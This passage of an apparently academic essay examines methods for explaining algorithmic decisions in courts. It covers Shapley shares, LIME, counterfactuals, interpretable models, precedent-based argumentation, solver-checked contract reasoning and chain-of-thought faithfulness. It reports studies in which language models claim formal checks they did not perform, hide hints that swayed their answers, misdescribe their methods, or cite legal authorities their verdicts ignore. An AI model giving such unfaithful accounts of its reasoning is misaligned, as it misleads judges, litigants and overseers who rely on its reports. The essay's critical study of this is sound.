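|---|---|---|
| No prior arrests | 10 | 30 |
| Prior arrests | 20 | 60 |

The defendant has both, so he scores 60, which is 50 more than someone with neither. How much of the 50 is due to the arrests? The answer depends on which fact comes first. If the arrests come first, they raise the score from 10 to 20, and the missed hearings then raise it by another 40. If the missed hearings come first, they add 20, and the arrests then add 30. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order:

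- Prior arrests: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20
- Missed hearings: (40 + 20) / 2 = 30

The shares add up to the full rise of 50. For any number of inputs, the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* are present. The term in square brackets is the amount *i* adds to the score when it joins *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, it is always one half. Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the total that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that an input that never affects the score gets nothing.

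These shares are easy to misread. Without the missed hearings, the score would fall by 40 points, to 20, and not by 30, as "Missed hearings: 30" suggests. Missed hearings alone add 20 points, the other fact alone adds 10, and the two together add a further 20. The formula splits that extra 20 equally between them. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing inside the model corresponds to it, and a lawyer could fairly argue that the model treats the combination as the real problem.

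Calculating the shares exactly requires a score for every combination of facts, which means 512 combinations for nine inputs and about 67 million for 26, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. The model also needs some value for age, so to leave out the defendant's age, the software replaces it with the ages of other people, called the reference population. Choosing a different reference population produces different shares.

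### What would have changed the suggestion?

The software in the bail case suggests detention for any score above 40. With the two-input model, the defendant would score 20 without his missed hearings and 30 without his arrests, so removing either fact reverses the suggestion. The explainer can correctly output "without the missed hearings, the software would not have suggested detention", and the same statement about the arrests would also be true. Both facts pass a test lawyers use for causation, which asks whether something would have happened but for a particular fact.

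A counterfactual explanation can change with the threshold. If the software suggested detention for scores above 25, only removing the missed hearings would reverse the suggestion. If it suggested detention for scores above 15, the defendant would have to remove both facts. The Shapley shares are 20 and 30 in all three cases because they explain the score. A counterfactual explains the suggestion, which depends on the score and on a threshold that an official chose. A defendant who thinks the threshold is too low will find either kind of explanation of little use unless it also states the threshold.

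### The same case in LIME

LIME fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the defendant's data, and here only four copies are possible. If it counts them equally, the best fit is 5, plus 20 for arrests, plus 30 for missed hearings. The 20 and 30 happen to match the Shapley shares, but the sum gives the defendant 55 instead of 60 because a weighted sum can't reproduce the extra points for having both.

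In practice, LIME gives more importance to copies that resemble the real person. If each changed fact halves a copy's importance, the weights become about 23 and 33, even though the defendant and the model are the same and only a setting in the explainer has changed. LIME also generates its copies at random, so two runs on a larger model can give different results.

Attribution methods can still help engineers find faults. But in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) compared such methods with the legal definitions in EU non-discrimination law and concluded that nobody should rely on them alone to guarantee that a model is fair.

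### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would use a model that people can read, so that it needs no separate explanation. She argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it. If a simpler explanation agrees with the model for 90 per cent of defendants, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a court cannot tell which defendants those are. Engineers also have to debug both the model and the explanation.

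Her argument is especially strong for COMPAS. Judging by its documentation, she says, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company published it. A court that ran LIME on COMPAS would be approximating a formula that the supplier could disclose.

Building a good readable model takes more work than it may seem to. The CORELS algorithm, which produced the three-rule list for Broward County, searches for the list that minimises

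share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where the developer sets λ. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. This search is hard for a computer, and Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts who could do the work. An advantage for a court is that λ puts a number on how much accuracy the developer was willing to give up for brevity.

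Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, used data from Broward County and Kentucky to test whether interpretable models are less accurate than black-box ones. They predicted six types of crime over six months and two years, and black-box models did not do significantly better on any of the twelve problems. Several of the interpretable models also beat COMPAS and the PSA in the places the interpretable models were designed for. They did less well elsewhere, so Wang and colleagues recommend building a separate model for each place and updating it. Rudin co-wrote the paper, but other researchers have found much the same about COMPAS. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) reports that a simple linear predictor matched its accuracy. The supplier took that result as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts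 well, which may be true, but the result hardly helps to justify keeping the model secret.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are more cautious, saying the evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest that complex methods help most with rich data such as text, audio and video, whereas court tools use a handful of facts like age and criminal record. They found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A court therefore probably gives up little accuracy by insisting on a readable model for risk scores built from a short table of facts, though it might give up a lot with a system that analyzes the case file.

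Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder alternative would make suppliers report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which courts could already require as a condition of purchase. Porębski, in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, goes further and would allow only interpretable models in criminal cases, partly because criminal courts must resolve doubts in favour of the accused and an approximate explanation adds new doubts. That argument applies better to verdicts than to bail decisions, where the judge is working with an uncertain prediction even if the formula is easy to read.

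### Readable, but is it right?

Even a readable formula gives no legal reason for the factors it uses or the points it assigns them. The PSA's scoring sheet clearly shows that, on the scale for new arrests, being 22 adds two points while a felony conviction adds one. The only justification given is that the points reflect how strongly each factor is associated with later arrests.

How much a statistical link to arrest matters depends on the decision. If a bail statute tells the judge to assess risk, the higher arrest rate among young people is at least relevant. At sentencing, the court is also supposed to respond to what the defendant did, so the link is a weaker reason for counting age. Karp (2023) argues that the American constitution bars courts from using a defendant's abstract beliefs at sentencing unless they are connected with the offence, and that factors in general risk tools lack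 such a connection. Some COMPAS questions raise a related worry. One asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and Rudin and colleagues doubt that a court should collect such an answer for this purpose.

The best response to this objection is that people can argue about a factor only if they know it is there. Severson and colleagues describe an earlier study in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which found that some of the PSA's factors, particularly those based on age, barely correlated with what defendants went on to do. A young defendant there could argue that the two points he received for his age lack even a statistical justification, which he could not do if the factor's weight were secret.

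### The judge, the defendant and the appeal court

A judge often knows facts that are not among the model's inputs. Suppose the defendant missed his hearing because he was in hospital. With the PSA, the judge can see that the missed hearing accounts for two of his three points and that his score would be 2 without it. With a COMPAS score, Rudin and colleagues argue, the judge cannot put the hospital stay on the same scale as the other facts, and so must either disregard the score or more or less follow it. Shapley shares would help a little, but a judge who subtracted them would get the wrong answer whenever facts interact, as in the two-input model. A counterfactual about the missed hearing would give the right answer, but the explainer might not produce one. Judges may not adjust scores this carefully in practice.

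The defendant mostly needs to find mistakes and to know which ones matter. A scoring sheet lets him check every entry and recalculate the score. Eric Loomis could check his answers but could not recalculate his score, because he did not have the weights. If a supplier will not disclose its formula, the next best explanation is probably a counterfactual for every recorded fact, showing what would change if that fact were removed, even if nothing would. This is more useful to the defendant than a ranked list of each fact's share of the score, and it takes one run of the model per fact.

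An appeal court can redo a PSA calculation from the court file. It can also confirm a counterfactual by running the old model once, if someone kept it. To reproduce an attribution, it needs the model, the explainer's settings, the reference population and any random numbers the explainer used.

Appeal courts also care about consistency. Doshi-Velez and colleagues list three questions that a legal explanation might answer: what the main factors were, whether changing one would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. Attribution is meant to answer the first question, and a counterfactual answers the second. Neither easily answers the third, because each describes one person at a time. If a 23-year-old with the same record got a lower score for risk of a new arrest, the PSA sheet shows that the two points for age explain the whole difference. The appeal judges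 would still have to decide whether the difference in age justifies the different scores.

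## Can an explanation take the form of a legal argument?

Lawyers routinely answer the appeal judges' question about two similar defendants by comparing both cases with earlier ones. If a court released the 23-year-old and detained the 22-year-old, a lawyer would look for a difference that earlier courts had treated as important, and would argue that a year of age was not such a difference. Researchers have been writing programs that argue like this for more than thirty years. Wyner and Bench-Capon, in *Argument Schemes for Legal Case-based Reasoning*, call reasoning with cases the most influential line of work in AI and law.

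AI explanations in the form of legal arguments began with HYPO, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley's program for American trade secrets law, where one company typically accuses another of misusing its secret. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes HYPO's three steps: one side cites a precedent, the other side contests it, and the first side can then rebut. Vincent Aleven's later program, CATO, helped law students learn to spot differences between precedents.

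Both programs treat a case as a list of factors, which are facts that tend to favour one side. A legal rule usually settles the matter once its conditions hold, whereas a court has to weigh factors against each other. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) notes that the absence of a factor favouring one side generally doesn't count in favour of the other. For example, a defendant gains no argument when the claimant cannot prove deception.

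### When a precedent binds

Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, use a trade secrets precedent that the claimant won with two factors on each side:

- p1: the defendant got the secret by deceiving the claimant
- p2: the claimant had taken security measures
- d1: the information was obtainable elsewhere
- d2: the claimant had disclosed it to outsiders

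Suppose a new claimant can prove p1, p2 and also that the defendant bribed an employee (p3), while the defendant can prove only d1. Compared with the earlier claimant, the new one has the bribery as an additional point in their favour and one fewer point against them. If the court found for the defendant, it would be rejecting a stronger case than the one that succeeded before.

The philosopher John Horty turned this kind of reasoning into an exact test. Write *P*(*c*) and *D*(*c*) for the claimant's and the defendant's factors in a precedent *c* that the claimant won, and *P*(*n*) and *D*(*n*) for those in the new case. The precedent forces a decision for the claimant if

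$$P(c) \subseteq P(n) \quad\text{and}\quad D(n) \subseteq D(c)$$

In words, the new claimant must have every factor that the old claimant had, and the new defendant must have no factor that the old defendant lacked. In the table below, d3 means that competitors could reverse-engineer the product.

| New case | Missing for the claimant | New for the defendant | Must the claimant win? |
|---|---|---|---|
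| p1, p2, p3 against d1 | nothing | nothing | Yes |
| p1, p3 against d1 | p2 | nothing | No |
| p1, p2, p3 against d1, d3 | nothing | d3 | No |

If p2 is missing or d3 is present, the court can distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference between the cases. The claimant may still win, but the precedent no longer guarantees it. The bribery doesn't make up for the missing security measures, because no earlier court has said that it does.

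This test assumes that the earlier court relied on everything in the claimant's favour. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) sought to explain how decisions constrain later courts while leaving them some freedom, and his "reason model" also records which factors the earlier court gave as its reason. If that court held that deception alone outweighed d1 and d2, a later claimant who proves deception but took no security measures must still win against d1, because a decision for the defendant would rank d1 above deception. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the simpler test, the "result model", as the special case in which all the winner's factors were equally decisive. A precedent can therefore bind under one model and not the other, so somebody has to work out the court's reason from the judgment.

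Some facts also come in degrees. If the claimant in the earlier case told 20 outsiders and still won, a new claimant who told 10 has a stronger case on that point. Prakken and Ratsma compare such values in the same way as they compare factors.

Real courts contradict each other, too. If another court had found for the defendant in a case with the same factors, p1, p2 and p3 against d1, precedent would require the next identical case to be decided for both sides. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) resolves such conflicts using the date of each decision and the rank of the court, much as a lawyer would. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) extends an argument-based method of explanation to conflicting precedents.

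### Which arguments stand

When no precedent binds, the parties argue about whether the differences matter. Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation framework offers a way to keep score. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which, and it ignores what the arguments are about. The most cautious way of evaluating them goes like this:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
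2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The accepted arguments form the grounded extension in Dung's theory. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either one, the procedure accepts neither. That seems right for decision support, since it leaves an open question to the judge.

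In a new case from Prakken and Ratsma, bribery and security measures support the claimant, while disclosure and a product that can be reverse-engineered support the defendant. The claimant cites the precedent about deception.

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A. The claimant won in the precedent and should win here | none |
| B. The precedent involved deception and this case does not | A |
| C. Competitors could reverse-engineer this product | A |
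| D. Bribery is as dishonest as deception and takes its place | B |
| E. Reverse engineering is another way to get the information elsewhere, which was already possible in the precedent | C |

Nothing attacks D or E, so they stand. They defeat B and C, which leaves A without a live attacker, and the claimant wins.

The defendant could then add argument F, that the claimant gave the secret away by selling the product, which is worse than the secret happening to be available elsewhere. F attacks E, and nothing attacks F. E is therefore defeated, C is reinstated, and A is defeated as a result. The judge can see that the citation now depends on whether selling the product counts as giving the secret away, and can ask the lawyers about that.

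The framework doesn't determine whether D is a good argument. CATO partly addressed this problem with a hierarchy that grouped specific factors under more abstract ones. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, one factor could substitute for another only if they had a common ancestor in the hierarchy. Bribery and deception qualify because both are questionable ways of getting a secret. Someone still has to create the hierarchy, and a party could dispute it.

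### From precedents to predictions

HYPO produced arguments as its output, whereas Prakken and Ratsma's program constructs an argument for another model's prediction. It needs the model's training data, the ability to run the model, and a list of which way each input tends to push the outcome, but it does not need to see inside the model. The program treats the training data as precedents. It cites one of the most similar past cases with the predicted outcome, lists the attacks an opponent could make, and finds a reply to each, and the complete set of replies is the explanation.

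With the bail software, the "precedents" would be past defendants. The explainer might cite a man whose record was slightly better than the 22-year-old's but who failed to appear. That comparison could be informative, but it has no legal authority, because no court ruled that the man should have been detained. Presenting a risk score in the language of precedent would therefore make it sound more like law than it is. The method fits outcome-prediction models better, because their training data record what judges decided.

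The experiments in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* used records of 7,032 phone company customers, 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms and records of 500 applicants for graduate study, but no legal data. For the average applicant, about 106 of the other 499 qualified as a "best" precedent, so the choice of which to show was fairly arbitrary. In the phone company data, the records of more than half of the customers conflicted with those of at least one other customer, whose facts supported the same outcome at least as strongly but who did the opposite.

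The method gives some warning of mistakes. Among the applicants, a past case forced the predicted outcome for 95 per cent of correct predictions but only 69 per cent of incorrect ones. With all the phone customers, the figures were 97 and 94 per cent, so the warning was almost useless. Prakken and Ratsma did not test whether people understood the explanations, and say such studies are still needed. They also assume that factors work independently of each other, unlike the arrests and missed hearings in the two-input risk score.

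### Is this the best form for law?

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that an explanation can take the form of a legal argument. They compare explanations that cite examples, explanations that state rules, hybrids of the two, and explanations built from arguments. They point out that court procedure consists of claims, objections and exceptions, and that new information can overturn a conclusion. A fixed explanation, however thorough, gives the affected person no way to respond. They conclude that arguments suit the contestability that European law calls for, while examples and rules "cannot be challenged".

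That last claim is too strong. The defendant's lawyer could challenge a rule-based PSA score by showing that the missed hearing was a clerical error, and could distinguish an example just as lawyers routinely distinguish precedents. A more defensible claim is that an argument graph shows where an objection applies and what follows if it succeeds. Prajescu and Confalonieri support their case with comparisons and worked examples, not with tests involving judges or litigants.

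One of those examples shows how easily a graph can go wrong. A publisher accuses a blogger of unlawfully using extracts from a book. The blogger replies, among other things, that he named the book and its author. In the graph, this reply attacks the publisher's main claim and nothing attacks the reply, so the claim fails under Dung's rules. In the paper, the publisher nevertheless wins, with a set of five arguments against the blogger's four. Dung's framework does not count arguments, and a court that did would favour the party that filed more of them.

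The graph is also doubtful. Under the Italian rule as the paper describes it, a permitted extract must both name its source and serve discussion or criticism, so naming the source alone should not defeat the claim. To the method's credit, anyone with the list of attacks can find both mistakes in a few minutes, while finding them in a page of fluent prose would take much longer.

### Arguing for an output is not explaining it

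A more serious objection is that the explanation may not be faithful. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their method shows how a different, more interpretable model can justify the prediction, and that the explanation "can fully deviate" from how the prediction model works.

They prove that their program can always defend the model's output if some past case had the same outcome and shares at least one factor that favours that outcome. If the program has no better reply to a difference between the two cases, it can assert that the difference does not matter.

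Suppose the model had predicted that the defendant would win the bribery case. The program could cite another of Prakken and Ratsma's precedents, which a defendant won despite bribery because the information was obtainable elsewhere and the claimant had disclosed it. The claimant would object that in this case the information was not obtainable elsewhere and there were security measures. The program could reply that reverse engineering is equivalent to obtaining the information elsewhere, and that security measures matter little for a product that anyone can take apart. The program can therefore produce a winning argument for either prediction, so a judge who sees only one argument learns very little about why the model made its prediction.

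A litigant who defeats the argument has therefore not shown that the model made a mistake, because she may have refuted a comparison the model never made. An argument of this kind would also be unlikely to meet the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard, which requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied".

It can still help with justification. The program's replies list the assumptions a judge would have to accept for the output to be right, such as that bribery is as bad as deception. A judge who accepts them can use them as a starting point for the reasons in the judgment, and one who rejects them has grounds to doubt the output. If a precedent requires the opposite result, the program can defend the output only by contradicting that precedent, which the judge would want to know.

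Rudin would say that a court should use a model that makes its predictions through arguments. Researchers have used such a model to classify the mushroom data. Its arguments are faithful because they produce the output, although a neural network first reduced the number of features. Prakken and Ratsma reply that the only way to find out which approach is right is to develop and test them all. That is reasonable for research, but a court buying software now should probably prefer a system whose arguments produce its output.

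*Soppia* (Araujo, 2025) describes a tool that a Brazilian labour judge built for setting compensation after workplace injuries. A language model scores each of 12 statutory criteria from 1 to 5, and each score is multiplied by a published weight, such as 2.5 for the chance of recovery or 0.6 for whether the offender apologised. The total determines a suggested range of compensation. The judge uses the tool in court work and invites lawyers to dispute the weights. Lawyers can calculate exactly how a change would affect the total. For example, raising the weight for an apology to 1 would add at most 2 points to a total that currently runs from 14.6 to 73.

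The scores are harder to dispute. If the model gives the victim's suffering a 4, the only explanation is the text it writes alongside the score, and the paper reports no test of whether it would give a 4 again. Factor-based systems have the same gap. Their logic doesn't cover a dispute about whether a locked door was enough, because it starts only after somebody has decided that "security measures" belongs on the list.

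### Letting a solver draw the conclusion

A stricter approach tries to take persuasion out of the reasoning. A language model translates a legal text into logical formulas, and a solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, draws the conclusion. If *P* is the text of a contract clause and *H* is a claim about it, there are three possible results:

- **Entailment:** *P* and not-*H* cannot both be true, so the clause guarantees the claim.
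- **Contradiction:** *P* and *H* cannot both be true, so the clause rules the claim out.
- **Neutral:** the clause settles neither.

The same formulas always have the same logical consequences, so a solver, unlike the argument program, cannot produce an argument for whichever answer it is given. Another expert can also rerun the check.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested how well this works on real contracts. They took 400 examples from ContractNLI, an existing collection built from 607 non-disclosure agreements, and relabelled them by the strict definitions above. They then extended the set to 610 by adding slightly altered claims that supplied a missing assumption.

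The relabelling moved 71 examples from entailment to neutral and 14 the other way. In one of the neutral examples, the clause lets the recipient use information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Many lawyers would accept that claim, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Ordinary legal reading routinely relies on such assumptions.

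Two annotators with training in formal reasoning agreed on only 81 per cent of the examples, with a kappa of 0.627, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether a claim was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled the disputes. Differences of a percentage point in accuracy on this test therefore mean little, and a system's score also depends on who annotated the examples.

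The researchers gave five language models the same task in four versions. In the plain version, the model received the annotators' guidelines and answered directly. In the structured version, it received the detailed instructions for formal reasoning but still answered directly. In the third version, it translated the text into logic and then reported a formal result itself. In the fourth, the solver Z3 computed the result from the model's translation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48 per cent.

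| Model | Plain | Structured | Model reports formal result | Z3 solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

The table only partly supports Wang and colleagues' claim that formal structure improves accuracy. Reporting a formal result beat the plain version for three of the five models, but by a wide margin only for Claude. The solver beat the plain version only for Claude, and with DeepSeek and Llama it did worse than always answering "neutral".

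Much of the solver's poor results came from broken code. The models had to write their formulas as programs for Z3, and after three rounds of repairs 23.6 per cent of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7 per cent of Llama's were still unusable, compared with none of Claude's. Leaving out the unusable programs would raise DeepSeek's score with the solver from 45 to about 59 per cent. Stronger models than these five are now available and would probably write fewer broken programs.

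### Formal results without formal reasoning

The third version of the task got the highest score in the study, but the models often reasoned informally and presented the answer as the result of a formal check, which should worry a court. Wang and colleagues compared the result each model reported with what the Z3 solver returned for the same formulas, and found cases where the model reported an entailment or a contradiction and the solver found neither. The paper calls this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen, or 28.6 per cent for Qwen without the invalid inputs.

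Some of these answers were correct, which helps to explain why the models could outscore the solver. A model that adds the assumption a clause needs without stating it will often reach the answer a lawyer would. But the judge would believe that a mechanical check had confirmed the answer when it had not, and would have less reason to look for the assumption. This is easier to prevent than most kinds of unfaithful explanation, because the court can insist on seeing the solver's own output and the formulas that went into it. Free-text reasoning cannot be checked this directly, as the next section discusses.

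The models also sometimes missed a conclusion that the solver correctly found in their own formulas. This was much rarer, at 0.7 to 4.4 per cent.

### Why translation remains the weak point

A solver guarantees only that its conclusion follows from the formulas, and it cannot check those formulas against the contract. If the contract is translated incorrectly, the solver's reasoning will still be valid, but it will apply to terms the parties did not agree to.

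The model sometimes adds things when it translates. One clause in the study required each party to return materials on request, and the claim was that the recipient could keep some information afterwards. The model's translation included permissions and surviving obligations that the clause did not mention. In other cases the model leaves out an assumption that any lawyer would make, and the solver returns "neutral". With DeepSeek's translations, the solver wrongly labelled 21.5 per cent of all the examples neutral when the clause did entail the claim. When the models answered directly, they tended to make the opposite error and find an entailment where there was none. Claude did this in 20.3 per cent of examples where the right answer was neutral, compared with 3.9 per cent when the solver used its translation.

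Better models should reduce the plain mistakes, but they will not settle which unstated assumptions the law allows. Trained annotators also disagreed about that. A lawyer could check the formulas against the text if she could read formal logic, but the defendant in the bail case almost certainly could not read it.

Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change a "neutral" result, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For the clause about purposes, the question would be whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which a lawyer can answer by reading it. They have not tested the idea, but it would let the lawyer make the legal judgment while the solver handles the logic.

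The same approach could check the hypothetical judge's draft reasons against the bail statute. If the translation were sound, a solver would report that a score of 60 and a missed hearing do not entail that every lesser measure would fail. The judge would then have to find on the evidence that every lesser measure would fail, or release the defendant.

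## Does a language model's written reasoning show why it reached its conclusion?

Most language models will, on request, set out steps or reasons for an answer in ordinary prose, which a defendant can read without knowing formal logic. Researchers call this written reasoning "chain of thought". It looks much more like a court judgment than a list of Shapley shares does, with a rule, a discussion of the facts and a result. A lawyer can dispute any sentence of it without special training.

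Suppose that, in its draft reasons for the bail case, the language model writes that the defendant should stay in jail because no lesser measure would bring him to court. It notes that he missed a hearing last year and that a phone reminder would probably not have helped. This could be an accurate record of how the model reached its recommendation. But the model could also have gone straight from the score of 60 to "detain" and then written the reasons that usually accompany detention, and the judge could not tell from the text which had happened.

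### How reasons can follow the answer

A language model generates each piece of text based on the text so far, so reasoning written before the answer can help to produce it, while reasoning written afterwards cannot. Models often do better on hard problems if they write out the steps first. The difficult case is reasoning that comes first but makes no difference, because the model's internal calculations already favour one answer and would lead to it whatever steps the model wrote.

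*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. A model works out that the third side is 13 and the perimeter is 30. If the question also contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32, the model may write the same steps but put 32 at the end, without mentioning the hint. A judge who types "I am minded to detain" before asking for a draft gives the model a similar hint.

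Barez and colleagues count written reasoning as faithful only if the stated steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them and not on something else, and they include every important cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound by the standards of its field. For a court, soundness is a question of justification rather than faithfulness, since a model could faithfully report relying on a bad argument.

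Since 2023, researchers have found cases where a language model's written reasoning did not show how it reached its answer. That year, Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues later put a suggested answer into the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. It relied partly on something like a memorised table of sums, but when asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

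Some researchers think tests with hints overstate the problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict how a language model would behave, with and without that model's explanations of itself. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. So the explanations contain information about how a model decides. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because an informative explanation can still omit the one influence that a litigant would want to challenge.

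### Swapping the authority

None of those experiments concerned law, where a great deal depends on the authority, meaning the statute, treaty article, precedent or clause said to govern the case. If a model writes that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights decides a case, a reader will assume that the verdict has something to do with Article 8. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested that assumption in October 2026. For human rights cases, their audit works like this:

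1. Give the model the facts of a decided case and ask whether the state violated a particular article.
2. Tell it to reason step by step, name the authority it relies on and end with a verdict.
3. Ask again with the same facts and a different article.
4. Compare the two verdicts.
5. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, read from the model's internal state which verdict it currently favours.

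They illustrate this with prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. Article 8 protects private life and Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, so a model that applies them should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

The study used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and ran 30 cases for each comparison. The models named the right authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their outputs, but their verdicts responded to a change of authority much less regularly.

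| Material | What the researchers swapped | Verdicts that changed, by model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | One Convention article for another | 31.0 to 65.5 |
| US Supreme Court opinions | One area of law for another | 30.0 to 76.7 |
| Non-disclosure agreements | One contractual obligation for another | 43.3 to 50.0 |
| CaseHOLD, a test on US precedents | The name of the cited case for "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0 to 21.7 |

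The high rate of naming is unsurprising, because the instructions required the models to name an authority and they usually did so in their first sentence. Sadhu and colleagues accept this, but argue that a reader learns almost nothing from seeing the name, because it appears whether or not the verdict depends on it.

The internal reading in step 5 uses the logit lens. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers that it updates as it processes text. The researchers convert the state at the end of each sentence into probabilities for the next word, as though the model had to answer immediately, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They count the model as committed at the first sentence after which the leading verdict no longer changes. If it had committed before naming the authority, the citation would look like an afterthought.

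This never happened on the human rights cases, but the test could hardly have come out differently, because the models named the authority in their opening sentence and the first reading came only at the end of that sentence. The researchers also checked whether models named the authority again after committing. Six models did so in 20 to 70 per cent of the cases comparing Articles 8 and 3, but this is also hard to interpret, since a model can use an article without repeating its name. The main evidence is therefore the comparison of verdicts.

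### What an unchanged verdict means

An unchanged verdict is often correct. If the facts violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, the right answer is "no violation" both times. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where exactly one of the two answers should be yes, so a model that was always right would change its verdict every time. Five models changed their verdicts in 21.4 to 53.3 per cent of the human rights cases and 33.3 to 66.7 per cent of the Supreme Court cases. Six models changed their verdicts in 50 to 66.7 per cent of the contracts.

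Those figures look damning next to 100 per cent, but 100 is the wrong comparison for models that make ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability *p* and its two mistakes are unrelated. Its verdict changes if both answers are right or both are wrong, so the expected rate of change is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time would change its verdict in 68 per cent of these cases, even if it always based its verdict on the authority in the question. A model that guessed at random would change it in 50 per cent. The table compares the rate this formula gives for each model's accuracy in the main audit with the rate Sadhu and colleagues observed (both in per cent).

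| Model | Human rights: expected | Observed | Supreme Court: expected | Observed | Contracts: expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 48 | 72 | 33 | 64 | 67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72 | 52 | 61 | 37 | 61 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 53 | 87 | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 | 21 | 61 | 47 | 61 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56 | 43 | 72 | 67 | 64 | 67 |

The calculation is rough, because a model's accuracy may differ between the two questions and each contracts figure is based on only 10 to 12 documents, but the pattern is fairly clear. Ordinary mistakes could explain the whole result for contracts. In both sets of court cases, however, every model changed its verdict less often than its mistakes would predict, sometimes by a wide margin. This would happen if a model often judged the facts to be bad, or harmless, and answered accordingly whichever article the question named.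 The audit's conclusion is therefore better supported for court cases than for contracts, although Sadhu and colleagues treat the contracts as confirming it.

The authority does have some influence. Rewording the question about Article 8 changed the verdict in 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of cases, while swapping in Article 3 changed it in 31.0 to 58.6 per cent. But even the lower range is troubling for a court, because those verdicts depended on phrasing that no lawyer would think mattered.

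Another check replaced the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing. In human rights cases, replacing Article 8 this way changed 10.0 per cent of Gemma-3-12B's verdicts and 51.7 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. A high figure may be the better result, although Sadhu and colleagues treat it as a sign of general instability and therefore a problem for their method. The Court had found a violation of Article 8 in half of the sample, and nobody can violate a provision that does not exist, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict about half the time.

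The CaseHOLD figures deserve the least weight. In that test, the model reads an excerpt from a judgment and chooses which of five legal holdings belongs in a gap. Sadhu and colleagues changed only the name of the cited precedent. A good lawyer would usually give the same answer, because later courts are bound by what the precedent decided, not by who the parties were. Testing whether a model depends on the precedent would require changing what the precedent decided. The researchers acknowledge that the name may have been redundant.

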